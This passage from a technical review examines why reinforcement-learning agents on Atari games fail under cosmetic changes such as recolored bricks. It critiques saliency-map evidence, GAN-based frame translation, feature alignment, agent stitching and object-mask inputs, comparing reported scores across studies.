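They report the same negative result for the other maps, but this slightly overstates the evidence. With blurring, all five correlations in ordinary play had the expected sign, ranging from −0.19 to −0.32. These correlations are weak, and after the enemies were moved, only one of the five was clearly different from zero. What people saw may have given some basis for the impression, but closeness apparently did not make an enemy salient.

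Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but can't establish an explanation. Their experiments support this, though they used only one algorithm and one arbitrarily chosen model. A more basic reason to agree is that a map measures influence on a single decision in a familiar frame, while a score depends on thousands of decisions, many of them made after the first mistake has put the agent in an unfamiliar situation.

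### Attention to the bricks in Breakout

Beylier and colleagues tried to address this criticism by comparing many agents and then testing what the maps suggested. Early in training, Breakout agents trained with each of the four algorithms shifted attention away from the bricks and the on-screen score toward the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved.

Attention in DQN and QR-DQN, which predicts a range of possible future scores for each action, then moved back to the bricks until they received about 60% of it. In A2C and PPO agents, the bricks' share stayed near 20%. Skill doesn't explain the gap, because QR-DQN scored about 400 points, like A2C and PPO, while DQN scored about 200.

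Adding up pixels favors large objects, and the wall is by far the largest object in the game, so the 60% is hard to interpret by itself. The algorithms can still be compared, since every agent was measured on the same 50 inputs. In smaller runs with three other saliency methods, including blurring, DQN and QR-DQN also favored the bricks.

The recoloring results agreed with the saliency maps, since new brick colors ruined the performance of only the DQN and QR-DQN agents. Recoloring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels to the bricks, had no measurable effect on any of the four agents, so the number of changed pixels can't account for the damage.

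The comparison covers only four algorithms, and the two that failed share more than attention to the bricks. Both learn from a replay buffer, a memory of past steps, so Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to 1 million steps, with three agents per setting. Attention to the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones, and the DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recolored bricks. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms because the learning rule stayed the same. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer can't be the whole explanation.

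A second behavioral test is less convincing. Beylier and colleagues built a Pong game with two balls and found that agents mostly played the ball that received more attention. But the rewards also favored that ball, so one could have predicted the result without a map. To check whether color mattered, they swapped the balls' colors, white (236, 236, 236) and yellow (255, 255, 0). But the agents received grayscale images, in which these colors have gray values of 236 and about 226, so the swap hardly changed the networks' input.

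### Why did one DQN keep its score with red bricks?

The DQN that Blüml and colleagues tested kept its score when all the bricks turned red (123 before, 144 after), though it should have failed if DQN agents depend on the bricks. Among the DQN variants, only i-DQN clearly dropped, from 259 to 103, and it still kept about 40% of its margin over random play. C51 fell from 41 to 23, but its confidence intervals overlap.

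The results conflict for DQN but agree much better for policy-gradient agents. In the HackAtari test, PPO failed with a recolored ball and paddle but not with red bricks, as expected of an agent that mostly ignores the wall.

| | Beylier and colleagues | Blüml and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New brick color | shade unstated | red |
| Gray value of the new color | unstated | unstated |
| Origin of the DQN agents | trained for the study with Stable-Baselines3, a public code library | taken from a published collection |
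| Replay buffer | 100,000 steps | unstated |
| Training length | missing from the list of settings | 200 million frames |
| Test | 10 episodes for each of 10 agents | 30 episodes over 3 seeds |
| DQN score on the original game | about 200 | 123 |

The shade could matter a great deal. In the emulator's usual palette, the six rows of bricks have gray values from about 85 (blue) to 148 (yellow) and average about 121. If the new red resembles the muted red of the top row, every brick becomes 110, a mild change overall. Pure red would give 76 and darken every row, while white would raise every row by more than 100. If Beylier and colleagues used a bright color, their agents faced a much harsher test than a red wall would have been.

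Color can't fully explain the result, though, because DQN and i-DQN were tested with the same red bricks and only one of them clearly did worse, so the trained networks must differ too. Their basic design probably isn't the reason, since the DQN agents in both studies use the same standard three convolutional layers and a layer of 512 units.

Bad luck in training probably doesn't explain Beylier and colleagues' result either. Their measure can't go below −1, which means a score of zero, so an average close to −1 implies that nearly all ten DQN agents failed. Chance could more easily explain the HackAtari result, because its three seeds may be three tests of a single trained network.

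The published agent kept its score, which seems to be the opposite of what its replay buffer would lead us to expect. DQN's buffer usually holds a million steps, and if the agent used one that large, it should have depended heavily on the bricks, judging by the buffer experiment. Its much longer training might have made a difference, but in Beylier's runs attention to the bricks grew during training, so there is no obvious reason to expect more training to help.

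The quickest way to settle this would be to test each study's DQN agents on both recolored versions and record the gray values of the bricks. If both sets of agents still play well with the red wall but fail with the other color, the shade explains the conflict. If each set performs as it did in its original study, the cause lies in training, and the next step would be to retrain DQN in one code library while varying the buffer size and the number of frames.

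Testing the other brick colors listed in HackAtari's *Modified Atari Games* would show whether the loss grows with the change in gray value. Black would be a poor choice because it hides the bricks against the background.

The DQN and i-DQN agents in the HackAtari study could also be used to test the maps, but nobody has published brick-attention figures for them. If the maps reveal what an agent depends on, the bricks should get a small share of DQN's attention and a large share of i-DQN's. It would be a clear counterexample if the bricks get 60% of a DQN's attention and the agent still plays normally when they turn red, provided that the color change is visible in grayscale.

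## Can translating the new picture into the old one restore play?

Fine-tuning adapts the network to the new picture. After it failed on Breakout, Gamrian and Goldberg did the opposite and adapted the picture to the network. They froze the trained policy and trained a second network, G, to redraw each frame of the altered game in the style of the original. The agent then acts on

policy(G(frame))

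instead of policy(frame).

If a cosmetic change makes the game draw the hidden state s as φ′(s) instead of φ(s), the ideal G turns φ′(s) back into φ(s). The frozen agent would then receive the same frames as in the original game and play just as well. No such G exists if the altered picture hides something the original shows. When one of the green lines in Breakout covers the ball, the frame doesn't show the ball's position, so G can at best estimate it.

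### Learning to translate without matching pictures

The obvious way to train G is to show it pairs of pictures of the same moment in both games. Gamrian and Goldberg wanted a method that works when nobody can supply such pairs, so they used unpaired translation. It relies on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The training works as follows:

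1. Collect two sets of images, one from the original game and one from the altered game. Gamrian and Goldberg let an untrained agent play both. The images are in no particular correspondence.
2. Create two generators. G redraws altered frames in the original style, and F redraws original frames in the altered style.
3. Create two discriminators, one for each style. The discriminator for the original style receives a mixture of real original frames and frames drawn by G, and learns to output the probability that a frame is real. G's training pushes that probability up for its own frames. A common loss for G is −log D(G(t)), where t is an altered frame and D is the discriminator. If D gives a redrawn frame a 10% chance of being real, the loss is about 2.3, and at 50% it falls to about 0.7.
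4. Add a penalty for failing to get back to the starting image. An altered frame t that goes through G and then F should come out unchanged, and so should an original frame s that goes through F and then G:

cycle loss = |F(G(t)) − t| + |G(F(s)) − s|

This last requirement is called cycle consistency. Without it, G could turn every altered frame into the same convincing picture of Breakout. The discriminator would not prevent this, because it checks whether a frame looks real, not whether the ball is in the right place. But the cycle loss would be high, because F could not recover the ball's position from a picture that never changes.

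Cycle consistency still doesn't guarantee the right translation. If G moved every ball to the mirror-image position and F moved it back, the cycle loss would be zero, and the redrawn frames could look real. The agent would then move its paddle to the wrong side. Most of van Driessel and Francois-Lavet's failed maze encoders had made a similar left-right swap. This mistake is less likely in picture translation because convolutional filters work on small neighborhoods, which makes copying a ball much easier than moving it across the screen.

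Gamrian and Goldberg compared two translation methods, CycleGAN and UNIT, which both use cycle consistency. CycleGAN's two generators are separate networks, while UNIT splits each generator into an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which draws an image from a code. To translate an altered frame, UNIT passes it through the encoder for altered frames and then the decoder for original ones. The last layers of the two encoders share their weights, as do the first layers of the two decoders, which encourages a common code for both styles. Each encoder-decoder pair must also reproduce images in its own style, and a penalty keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution. This design suits Breakout, where the ball, paddle and bricks look the same in both versions.

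### Breakout with translated frames

The main result comes from UNIT. Gamrian and Goldberg also compared UNIT with CycleGAN. They trained both for 500,000 steps, had the frozen agent play with the current translator after every 1,000 steps, and reported the highest score.

| Added to Breakout | No translation | UNIT, main result | UNIT, comparison | CycleGAN, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 3 | 362 | 399 | 26 |
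| Moving square | 0 | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Green lines | 2 | 300 | 314 | 273 |
| Diagonals | 0 | 338 | 338 | 253 |

The agent had scored 302 on the original game, so translation fully restored its play. Both methods succeeded on three of the four versions. CycleGAN's failure on the rectangle is surprising, since removing the rectangle changes only 24 pixels. Gamrian and Goldberg suggest that UNIT's shared weights help when the two styles are very similar. That is plausible, but an unlucky training run could also explain the failure, since only one result is reported for each method and version.

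The translations were far from perfect. Some frames showed bricks the agent had already knocked out, and others had smudged bricks. Sometimes the ball was missing or in the wrong place, especially where a green line had covered it.

*Visual Transfer for Reinforcement Learning via Wasserstein Domain Confusion* (Roy and Konidaris, 2020) explains why translation handles small objects worst. Translation networks minimize an error averaged over all pixels, so large areas count for much more than small ones. In an 80 by 80 image, a two-pixel ball makes up about 0.03% of the picture. Leaving it out barely affects the average error, but the agent needs the ball more than anything else on the screen.

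Play probably survived these errors because most of them were brief or unimportant. The agent's LSTM memory should let it follow a ball that vanishes for a frame or two. Wrongly drawn bricks should matter even less, since several other Breakout agents kept their scores when the whole wall turned red. But Gamrian and Goldberg found that poor translations did make the agent fail, and that some versions needed longer training to fix this.

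Because the untrained agent that collected the images rarely hit anything, the translators had trained almost entirely on nearly complete walls. An agent with 300 points has cleared much of the wall, so the translators also had to handle frames quite unlike their training images. Their translations were still good enough for the agent to keep playing.

### Choosing the translator by its score

Gamrian and Goldberg call their method zero-shot, but they chose the translator based on the agent's score in the altered game. They stopped training the translator once the agent reached 300 points, which they considered a high score. This may be why two of the main results are exactly 300.

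The method therefore used rewards from the altered game, but only to choose among a few hundred saved translators, whereas ordinary training uses rewards to adjust every weight in the policy. Someone who had only pictures of the new game, without its score, could not have chosen the translator this way.

Choosing the best of many test games also inflates the result. An agent's score varies from game to game, so the highest of several hundred scores partly reflects luck. Measuring how well the chosen translator works would require new games that weren't used to choose it. Luck can't turn a score of 3 into 362, so translation does greatly improve play, but the agent's average score with translated frames may be lower than the table suggests.

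The frame count has a similar problem. Gamrian and Goldberg report that the Breakout translators needed 100,000 frames of the altered game, compared with 43 million for the agent's original training. For Road Fighter, they report 250,000 frames, including the games used to choose the translator. They don't say whether the Breakout figure includes those games, but it probably doesn't, since 100,000 is also the size of the image collection for most of the Breakout versions.

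The frames from these games could easily outnumber the training images. In the comparison, the best UNIT translator for the diagonals came after 380,000 training steps, or about 380 test games. If each game lasted 1,000 frames, they would add 380,000 frames to the reported 100,000. The total of 480,000 is almost five times the reported figure but only about a ninetieth of 43 million. The method therefore does save many game frames, even if the published ratio of 430 to 1 overstates the saving. The ratio also leaves out the computing needed to train the translator and to run it on every frame of play.

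One way to choose a translator without using the score is to replay the same joystick inputs in both versions of a game, which produces matching frames, and check whether the policy chooses the same action for a translated frame as for the real original. An experimenter could also use the matching frames to train G directly, without discriminators or cycles. This is possible for most altered Atari games, but it would defeat the purpose of a method designed for cases without matching frames.

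### Road Fighter and its bonus cars

Breakout with an added rectangle is easy to translate because nearly everything in the picture should stay the same. Gamrian and Goldberg also trained an A2C agent on the first level of Road Fighter and tested it on the next three. The roads in those levels differ too, so even a perfect translator could not turn them into the first level without misrepresenting where the road goes.

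| Level | No translation | UNIT, main result | UNIT, comparison | CycleGAN, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 5,350 | 5,350 to 5,750 across reported runs | 6,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 5,350 | 5,350 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 0 | 2,050 | 2,300 | 2,700 |

UNIT, run for comparison, scored 5,750 on level 2. CycleGAN scored higher than UNIT on levels 2 and 4 but much lower on level 3, so neither method is clearly better here.

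Translation took the agent from no points to a respectable score, but it still missed some points because of the translator's mistakes. In Road Fighter, the player earns points by hitting bonus cars but can crash by hitting ordinary ones. The translator sometimes redrew bonus cars in red, which made them look like ordinary cars. The agent had learned to avoid ordinary cars, so it steered around these too and didn't earn the bonus.

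Neither part of the training does much to prevent this mistake. The discriminator accepts a red car as real because the original level contains red cars, and the wrong color affects only a few pixels. The translation looks good and keeps the car in the right place, but it removes a distinction that the reward depends on.

Gamrian and Goldberg then used the translated games as a starting point for more learning. They recorded five games played through the translator and trained an agent for 500 steps to imitate the recorded actions, combining this with further A2C training on the new level. The player in the recordings misses bonuses and makes mistakes, but the agent can improve on this play because it also learns from the game's rewards. Its scores rose above 10,000 on all three levels. This is a good practical result, but it no longer tests the old policy, because the agent has trained on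 the new level.

### From one Atari game to another

A translator that can remove a rectangle from Breakout might also turn one game into another. Sobol, Wolf and Taigman (2018), in *Visual Analogies between Atari Games for Studying Transfer Learning in RL*, tried this at about the same time with two groups of games, one about returning a ball (Pong, Breakout and Tennis) and one about shooting from a spaceship (Demon Attack and Assault).

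Translating the raw frames was too hard, so they simplified the frames first. They rotated Pong so that its paddle moved in the same direction as Breakout's, removed the background, reduced the picture to black and white, and thickened the remaining shapes so that a ball of one or two pixels would not get lost. They also had to add a term to UNIT's loss to keep the translator from collapsing to a narrow range of outputs. They stopped training when the translations looked right to them, which avoids using the game's score but depends on human judgment.

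The resulting pictures were convincing, with balls and paddles in corresponding places. Sobol and colleagues then tried three ways to help an agent learn the new game:

- **Pretraining** first trains the agent on frames of the old game redrawn as the new one, then continues on the new game.
- **Continuous transfer** mixes redrawn frames with real frames of the new game throughout training.
- **Distillation** trains a network to imitate the old policy acting through the translator, then uses its convolutional layers to start a new agent.

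Pretraining gave some advantage in seven of the eight directions, while each of the other methods did so in only three. These counts rest on a subjective rating of learning curves averaged over three runs, and the lowest rating includes agents that led early but then lost their lead. Sobol and colleagues describe their success as moderate. They also told the agent how the actions in one game corresponded to those in the other, so the results apply to transfer with that help.

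The weak results are likely due in part to the games' different rules. In Pong, a good player wins points quickly, while in Breakout a longer game gives more chances to score. When Sobol and colleagues changed Pong's reward to give a point for every successful return, pretraining on it helped an agent learn Breakout considerably faster, though its final score was hardly better. The pictures had not changed, so the gain came from making the tasks more alike. Cosmetic changes leave the task identical, so these modest results are no reason to doubt translation in those cases.

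*Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a related method for transferring an agent from Pong to Breakout. The method fine-tunes an A3C network on real and redrawn Breakout frames at the same time, again with a fixed table of matching actions.

### Aligning features instead of pictures

A policy needs only the internal features that its early layers would have computed from a picture of the old game. Many later methods therefore align these features instead of generating images.

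Carr, Chli and Vogiatzis (2018), in *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari*, applied this idea to Pong, Breakout and Tennis. They recorded 100,000 feature vectors from a trained agent and 100,000 frames of a new game under random play. They then trained an encoder on the new frames, using a discriminator to train its outputs to resemble the recorded features. The encoder also had to keep enough information to reconstruct each frame. They used this encoder to initialize a new agent, which still had to learn its policy from scratch.

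Agents that started from Breakout features settled on a winning strategy in Pong about 800,000 samples sooner than fresh agents, but they finished with a lower score, winning by about 19 points. Agents that started from Pong features learned Breakout faster than fresh agents and finished at about the same level. These results are averages over five runs.

Roy and Konidaris compared feature alignment directly with picture translation. Their method, WAPPO, trains a PPO agent on the original game while giving it unlabeled images, but no rewards, from the altered game. A second network, the critic, learns to give high scores to features from one version and low scores to those from the other. The gap between the average scores estimates how far apart the two sets of features are, and training reduces this gap while improving the agent's play.

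VR Goggles, a competing translation method, redraws altered frames for a frozen PPO agent. It outperformed WAPPO on Visual Cartpole, a simple pole-balancing task in which the cart and pole fill much of the picture. WAPPO did better on Procgen, a collection of 16 more complex games in which Roy and Konidaris changed only the appearance. Of the four methods tested, WAPPO scored highest on 14 of the easy versions and 12 of the hard ones.

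This fits their argument that translators neglect small objects, but it doesn't prove it. WAPPO often learned to play the original game better too, while VR Goggles had to use the plain PPO agent, so some of WAPPO's lead may come from a better policy. Translation is attractive mainly because it can repair an agent that is already trained. WAPPO can't do this, because it needs images with the new look while it trains the agent.

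*Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2021) also reports better results than picture translation on a car-racing game and a driving simulator. The agent first learns a common description of several visual styles, then learns to drive from that description in one of those styles. Here too, the common description has to be learned before the policy is trained.

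### Joining parts of separately trained agents

Another approach treats a trained network as two parts that can be recombined. The encoder (the convolutional layers) turns the screen into features, and the controller turns those features into actions. If one agent has learned to see the new colors and another has learned the task, joining the first agent's encoder to the second's controller might produce an agent that can do the task in the new colors.

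Simply connecting the two parts fails because separately trained networks arrange their features differently. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024), in *R3L*, solve this by describing each frame through its similarity to a fixed set of reference frames, called anchors. If x is the feature vector of the current frame and a₁ to a_d are those of the anchors, the controller receives

z = [cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, a_d)],

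where cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Suppose one network represents a frame as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The frame's description is then [1, 0]. If another network has rotated everything by 90 degrees, the frame becomes (0, 1) and the anchors (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the description is still [1, 0].

The anchors must show the same moments in both visual styles. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes two ways to obtain them, either by replaying identical actions in both versions, which requires a deterministic game, or by applying a known change to the pixels. During training, the anchors' features shift as the encoder learns. R3L slows this shift with a running average that keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each update.

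The method works well in CarRacing, where an agent drives around a track seen from above. With different grass colors, the joined agents averaged 776 to 810 points, close to the 797 to 832 points of R3L agents trained as a whole. Joined agents without the anchor descriptions scored between −4 and 175. The results were worse with a distant camera and a task that punished fast driving.

Ricciardi and colleagues also tested three Atari games with plain, green and red backgrounds. The table gives the range of average scores across the color combinations.

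| Game | R3L agent trained as a whole | Joined parts, with R3L | Joined parts, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 to 21 | −7 to 8 | −21 to −20 |
| Boxing | 88 to 95 | 11 to 66 | −38 to −18 |
| Breakout | 77 to 146 | 14 to 71 | 7 to 15 |

R3L helps in every game but doesn't come close to restoring normal play. The Pong scores have standard deviations of 17 to 20 on a scale from −21 to 21, so some joined agents win nearly every point while others lose nearly every point. In Breakout, R3L lowers scores even before any parts are exchanged. On the plain background, ordinary agents scored 298 and R3L agents scored 146.

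The main difficulty in Pong is evidently matching two separately trained networks, not the background color. Joining parts from two agents trained on the same color gave average scores of 0, −7 and 6, no better than mixing colors. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that Atari games demand more precision than CarRacing, because a slightly misplaced paddle loses the point in Pong, while a driver can correct a small mistake on the next stretch of road.

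A newer method needs no special training. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) use matching frames to fit a single affine map, Wx + b, from one ordinary agent's features to another's. Agents joined this way scored 786 to 859 across the grass colors in CarRacing. In LunarLander, where the player must land a spacecraft gently, they averaged only 8 to 52 points under normal gravity, compared with about 200 for agents trained as a whole.

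The mapped features were very similar in both games, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 or more, but the agent could only drive the car and failed to land the spacecraft. Feature similarity therefore predicts how well an agent will play no better than the visual quality of a translated picture does. In both cases, the reliable test is to let the agent play.

A more basic limitation for purely cosmetic changes is that these methods need an encoder from an agent that has already learned to play with the new look. If only the background of Pong has changed, that agent can play the game itself. Joining parts is useful when both the look and the task vary. With four looks and four tasks in CarRacing, Ricciardi and colleagues could train four agents in 13 hours instead of all 16 combinations in 52.

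### Translation in driving and robotics

Picture translation is still used outside Atari. In *Prompt-based Visual Alignment for Zero-shot Policy Transfer*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize the GAN approach, including Gamrian and Goldberg's, because its training is unstable and its data requirements violate the zero-shot condition. Their translator for a driving simulator learns from a few hundred images in several kinds of weather. A pretrained model that links images with text helps it change the weather while preserving the rest of the scene. The agent then trains on the translated images and can drive in weather that neither it nor the translator has seen. This meets a stricter standard of zero-shot transfer, but the agent has to train with the translator from the start.

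Although diffusion models now dominate image generation, *Sim2real Image Translation Enables Viewpoint-Robust Policies from Fixed-Camera Datasets* (2026) notes that GANs still compete with the best diffusion methods at translation. It suggests this may be because diffusion models are good at producing many different plausible images, while translation often has only one right answer. That is true of Breakout, where drawing the ball in another plausible place would ruin the agent's next move.

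Other recent robotics work aligns features rather than translating images. *RAIL* (2026) aligns the encoders of two agents that receive different kinds of observations. A new policy trained only on the first agent's observations then works with the second agent's encoder, and does at least as well as an agent trained directly on the second agent's observations. *UniLatent* (2026) aligns features between different robots, and points out that masking the old robot out of an image can remove details the policy needs, such as the gripper's position.

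*World Translation* (2026) reports a case in which translating observations failed. Its translator was meant to correct a simulator's prediction of what a robot would observe next. The discriminators could usually distinguish simulated from real data using only the current observation and action, so they did not rely on the predicted observation. The translator therefore received no useful training signal, and training collapsed almost immediately. Translating a compact description of the motion instead of the full observation solved the problem.

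## Which agents and training methods are less sensitive?

Translation and fine-tuning are attempts to fix an agent after it has failed. Researchers have also tried to train agents that fail less, by changing the learning algorithm and network, varying the images in training, discouraging overfitting, or giving the agent objects instead of raw pixels. Object inputs give by far the best results on recolored Atari games, partly because the experimenter has already done some of the agent's work by identifying the objects.

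### IMPALA's advantage

IMPALA was the most robust of the six pixel-based algorithms in the HackAtari test. Blüml and colleagues report that its average score across the altered games stayed above that of a professional human tester. They also report that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games used in their human study. (Raw scores fell by more than half in only nine, so the tenth presumably comes from the correction for random play.)

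Both results can be true because an agent can lose most of its score and still beat the tester. IMPALA's Breakout score fell from 303 to 76 with a red ball and paddle, but the tester scored only about 30. The 15 changes in the human study were also harder for agents than the full set of 32, because the researchers picked changes on which most agents did badly.

IMPALA did best on some of the changes to gameplay:

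| Game and change | DQN | i-DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, positions switched | 92 → 47 | 96 → 67 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Fishing Derby, fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 32 → 20 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 33 → 0 | 31 → 39 | 33 → 11 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

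IMPALA crossed the road easily in one version of Freeway with stopped cars but did badly in the other, while PPO did the reverse.

IMPALA loses almost all of its lead when the changes are purely cosmetic. It kept a quarter of its skill in recolored Breakout, but otherwise did about as badly as PPO on the changes that ruined the other agents' performance.

Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's robustness likely comes from its distributed data collection, its smoother policy updates and a correction called V-trace. In IMPALA, many copies of the agent play at once, often with a slightly outdated policy. V-trace gives less weight to steps with actions that the current policy is less likely to take than the outdated one. If the outdated policy gave an action a probability of 0.6 and the current policy gives it 0.3, that step's correction to the value estimate counts half as much.

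None of these explanations is convincing for changes in appearance. V-trace corrects for old data, and it isn't obvious why that would make a network less sensitive to color. PPO also collects data from several games at once (ten in this study) and limits the size of its updates. The researchers didn't test any of the three features separately.

IMPALA's network is another possible explanation, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of PPO's network. The main text says that PPO uses the standard small convolutional network and that only IMPALA has a more complex one, while the appendix says that PPO uses an IMPALA-style convolutional encoder. The network could explain IMPALA's lead if the main text is right, but if the appendix is right, the larger encoder did little to help PPO, which scored 4 in recolored Breakout. Training both algorithms with both networks would show whether the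 network explains the lead.

The IMPALA agents also needed different game software, so the researchers tested them on a separate machine. This difference from the other agents probably matters less than the network does.

Beylier and colleagues compared four algorithms more cleanly by using the same network for all of them. Only DQN and QR-DQN failed on recolored bricks, so the algorithm can matter, although each used its own standard settings, including the replay buffer.

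Longer training may also make an agent more brittle. In a separate study of object masks, a pixel-based PPO agent trained for 40 million frames saw its Breakout score fall from 148 to 36 when the ball and paddle were recolored red. The HackAtari PPO agent, trained for 200 million frames, fell from 391 to 4 on the recolored game. The networks may have differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training time, but it agrees with the finding in Amidar that longer training slightly reduced an agent's ability to handle changes.

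### Training on varied pictures

If an agent fails because it has seen only one background, showing it many during training is a natural remedy, but this can make learning harder. Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018), in *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 Atari games with driving videos as backgrounds. Many agents learned far worse than they did with the usual black background. Random Gaussian noise usually did less harm than the videos.

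Videos are probably harder for agents to ignore than noise because they contain edges and shapes that move smoothly, like a game's own objects. Noise changes independently from pixel to pixel, so a filter that averages over a small area removes much of it.

Training and testing drew on the same 840 videos, so this experiment tests how well agents learn with distractions present, not how they react to a background they have never seen. An agent that did well may have learned to ignore backgrounds in general or only to cope with those videos. Testing it on new videos, and on the ordinary black screen, would help distinguish these possibilities.

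Data augmentation is an easier way to add variety. It alters the recorded pictures during training, for example by shifting, cropping or recoloring them, without changing the game. Researchers have used it widely in other visual control tasks, but there seem to be no published scores for augmented agents on recolored Atari games.

An agent trained with augmentation that only brightens or darkens the whole picture might still fail when HackAtari recolors one boxer in Boxing. Whole-picture changes affect both boxers together, so the brighter one stays brighter, while HackAtari's recoloring can leave one boxer much closer in brightness to its opponent. Recoloring each object separately during training would match the test better, provided that the objects stay visible in grayscale.

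JAXtari, the collection of rebuilt games, makes it practical to randomize a game's appearance during training because users can change an object's colors directly in the code. Delfosse and colleagues propose randomizing both appearance and rules, but they report no results for agents trained this way. Their ordinary pixel-based PPO agents failed in several games after changes that only replaced the drawn characters.

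Training an agent in more varied situations may also help, as random starts did in Amidar. But new starting positions don't expose the network to new colors, so there is less reason to expect them to help with recoloring.

### Regularization and adversarial training

Overfitting is an old problem in machine learning, and early attempts to make Atari agents more general borrowed the usual remedies. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, the study of Atari's built-in game modes, used two of them. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. A weight penalty adds a cost proportional to

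w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …

to the training loss, where the w's are the network's weights. The network then keeps a large weight only if it reduces the rest of the loss enough to justify the cost.

Regularization helped agents relearn Breakout with hidden bricks, but that mode changes more than the game's appearance, and the gain came after long fine-tuning. The result is evidence that regularization can produce features that are easier to reuse, but only weak evidence that a regularized agent could handle a new color scheme without further training.

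Adversarial training involves finding the tiny pixel changes that would most disturb the network's choice of action and training the network to resist them. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether this also protects Atari agents against more ordinary image changes, such as blurring or a slight rotation. Agents with adversarial training were less robust to these changes than agents with standard training.

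That result is less surprising given the sizes of the changes. Adversarial training for Atari typically changes each pixel by at most one or a few gray levels out of 255, while turning a white boxer pure red changes its pixels by 179 levels. A network can be very stable under small changes and still react badly to much larger ones.

Nobody seems to have tested dropout, weight penalties or adversarial training on HackAtari, so it is still unclear whether they help with recolored games. Blüml and colleagues mention newer ways to make networks more stable, such as removing many of their connections or limiting how sharply their output can change, but they didn't test these either. Later research on altered Atari games has focused more on the agent's input.

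### Removing the background

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, replace the ordinary screen with simplified pictures. First, a program finds a rectangular box around each object. The researchers then use the boxes to make one of four inputs:

- **Object masks** keep the pixels inside the boxes, including their shades, and make everything else black.
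- **Binary masks** fill every box with white, so all objects become plain blocks.
- **Class masks** give each type of object its own fixed shade.
- **Planes** put each type of object in a separate image layer.

A convolutional network then learns from the simplified pictures with PPO, as it would from the ordinary screen. Object, binary and class masks are the same size as the usual input, so the network needs no changes. Planes make the input larger, and training with them took 6 to 10 hours per run instead of 2 to 4.

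Object masks remove the background but keep the objects' new shades, while binary masks remove both. Comparing them therefore separates protection against background changes from protection against changes in the objects' shades. All the agents in the next table trained for 40 million frames, so comparing them is fairer than comparing the agents that use masks with HackAtari's PPO agent, which trained five times as long.

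| Game and change | Ordinary pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 148 → 36 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 566 → 163 | 554 → 315 | 525 → 535 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 → 23 | 33 → 23 | 33 → 33 |
| River Raid, second color set | 7,888 → 414 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |

Removing the background nearly solves the problem in River Raid, where the new color set also changes the river. It doesn't help at all in Freeway, and in Breakout the agent still loses more than half its score. Binary masks solve all four cases because they also remove the objects' appearance.

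Agents given object masks learned well from much less information. In Ms. Pac-Man, they outscored agents given ordinary pixels, even though the masks remove the maze walls. The agents presumably learned where the walls were by playing, since the maze was always the same.

That becomes a weakness when the layout or the rules change:

| Input | Pong, opponent stands still | Freeway, cars stopped | River Raid, straight river |
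|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 17 → −7 | 31 → 8 | 7,888 → 8,104 |
| Object masks | 18 → 12 | 33 → 0 | 7,948 → 2,909 |
| Binary masks | 19 → 12 | 33 → 0 | 7,958 → 2,703 |
| Class masks | 19 → 3 | 32 → 7 | 7,803 → 2,885 |
| Planes | 19 → 17 | 33 → 22 | 7,990 → 2,883 |

In River Raid, agents that saw masks were more brittle than the agent that saw ordinary pixels. The masks left out the river banks, so the agents had to learn the river's usual course, which didn't help when the river became straight. The pixel-based agent could see the new banks and did as well as before.

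The masks did help in Pong, where a network can use the opponent's paddle as a stand-in for the ball. When Blüml and colleagues hid the opponent completely, all four kinds of mask agent still won 21 to 0 in tests without sticky actions. The researchers suggest that convolutional filters favor nearby objects, which leads the agent to use the ball that bounces off its own paddle. This may be part of the explanation, but ordinary pixel-based agents also have convolutional filters, so the filters can't fully explain the result. Results varied a lot when the opponent stood still. In tests without sticky actions, the binary-mask agent scored 11, with an interval from −2 to 20.

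### An extractor that already has the answer

The mask results depend on finding the objects correctly in the recolored game. These experiments used OCAtari, which reads the objects' positions from the console's memory. The game stores the paddle's position in the same place whatever its color, so OCAtari can locate a red paddle without having to recognize it in the image.

A binary-mask agent receives almost the same input before and after a recoloring, because the extractor removes the color change before the input reaches the network. Its steady score in recolored Breakout is therefore not evidence that the network has learned more general visual features.

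Object masks are a more informative test than binary masks because the network still has to deal with the new shades. In Breakout, agents given object masks kept about 46% of their score, compared with 24% for agents given ordinary pixels. This gain from removing the background is much smaller than the gap between binary masks and ordinary pixels. The object-mask test also still relies on OCAtari to find the boxes around objects.

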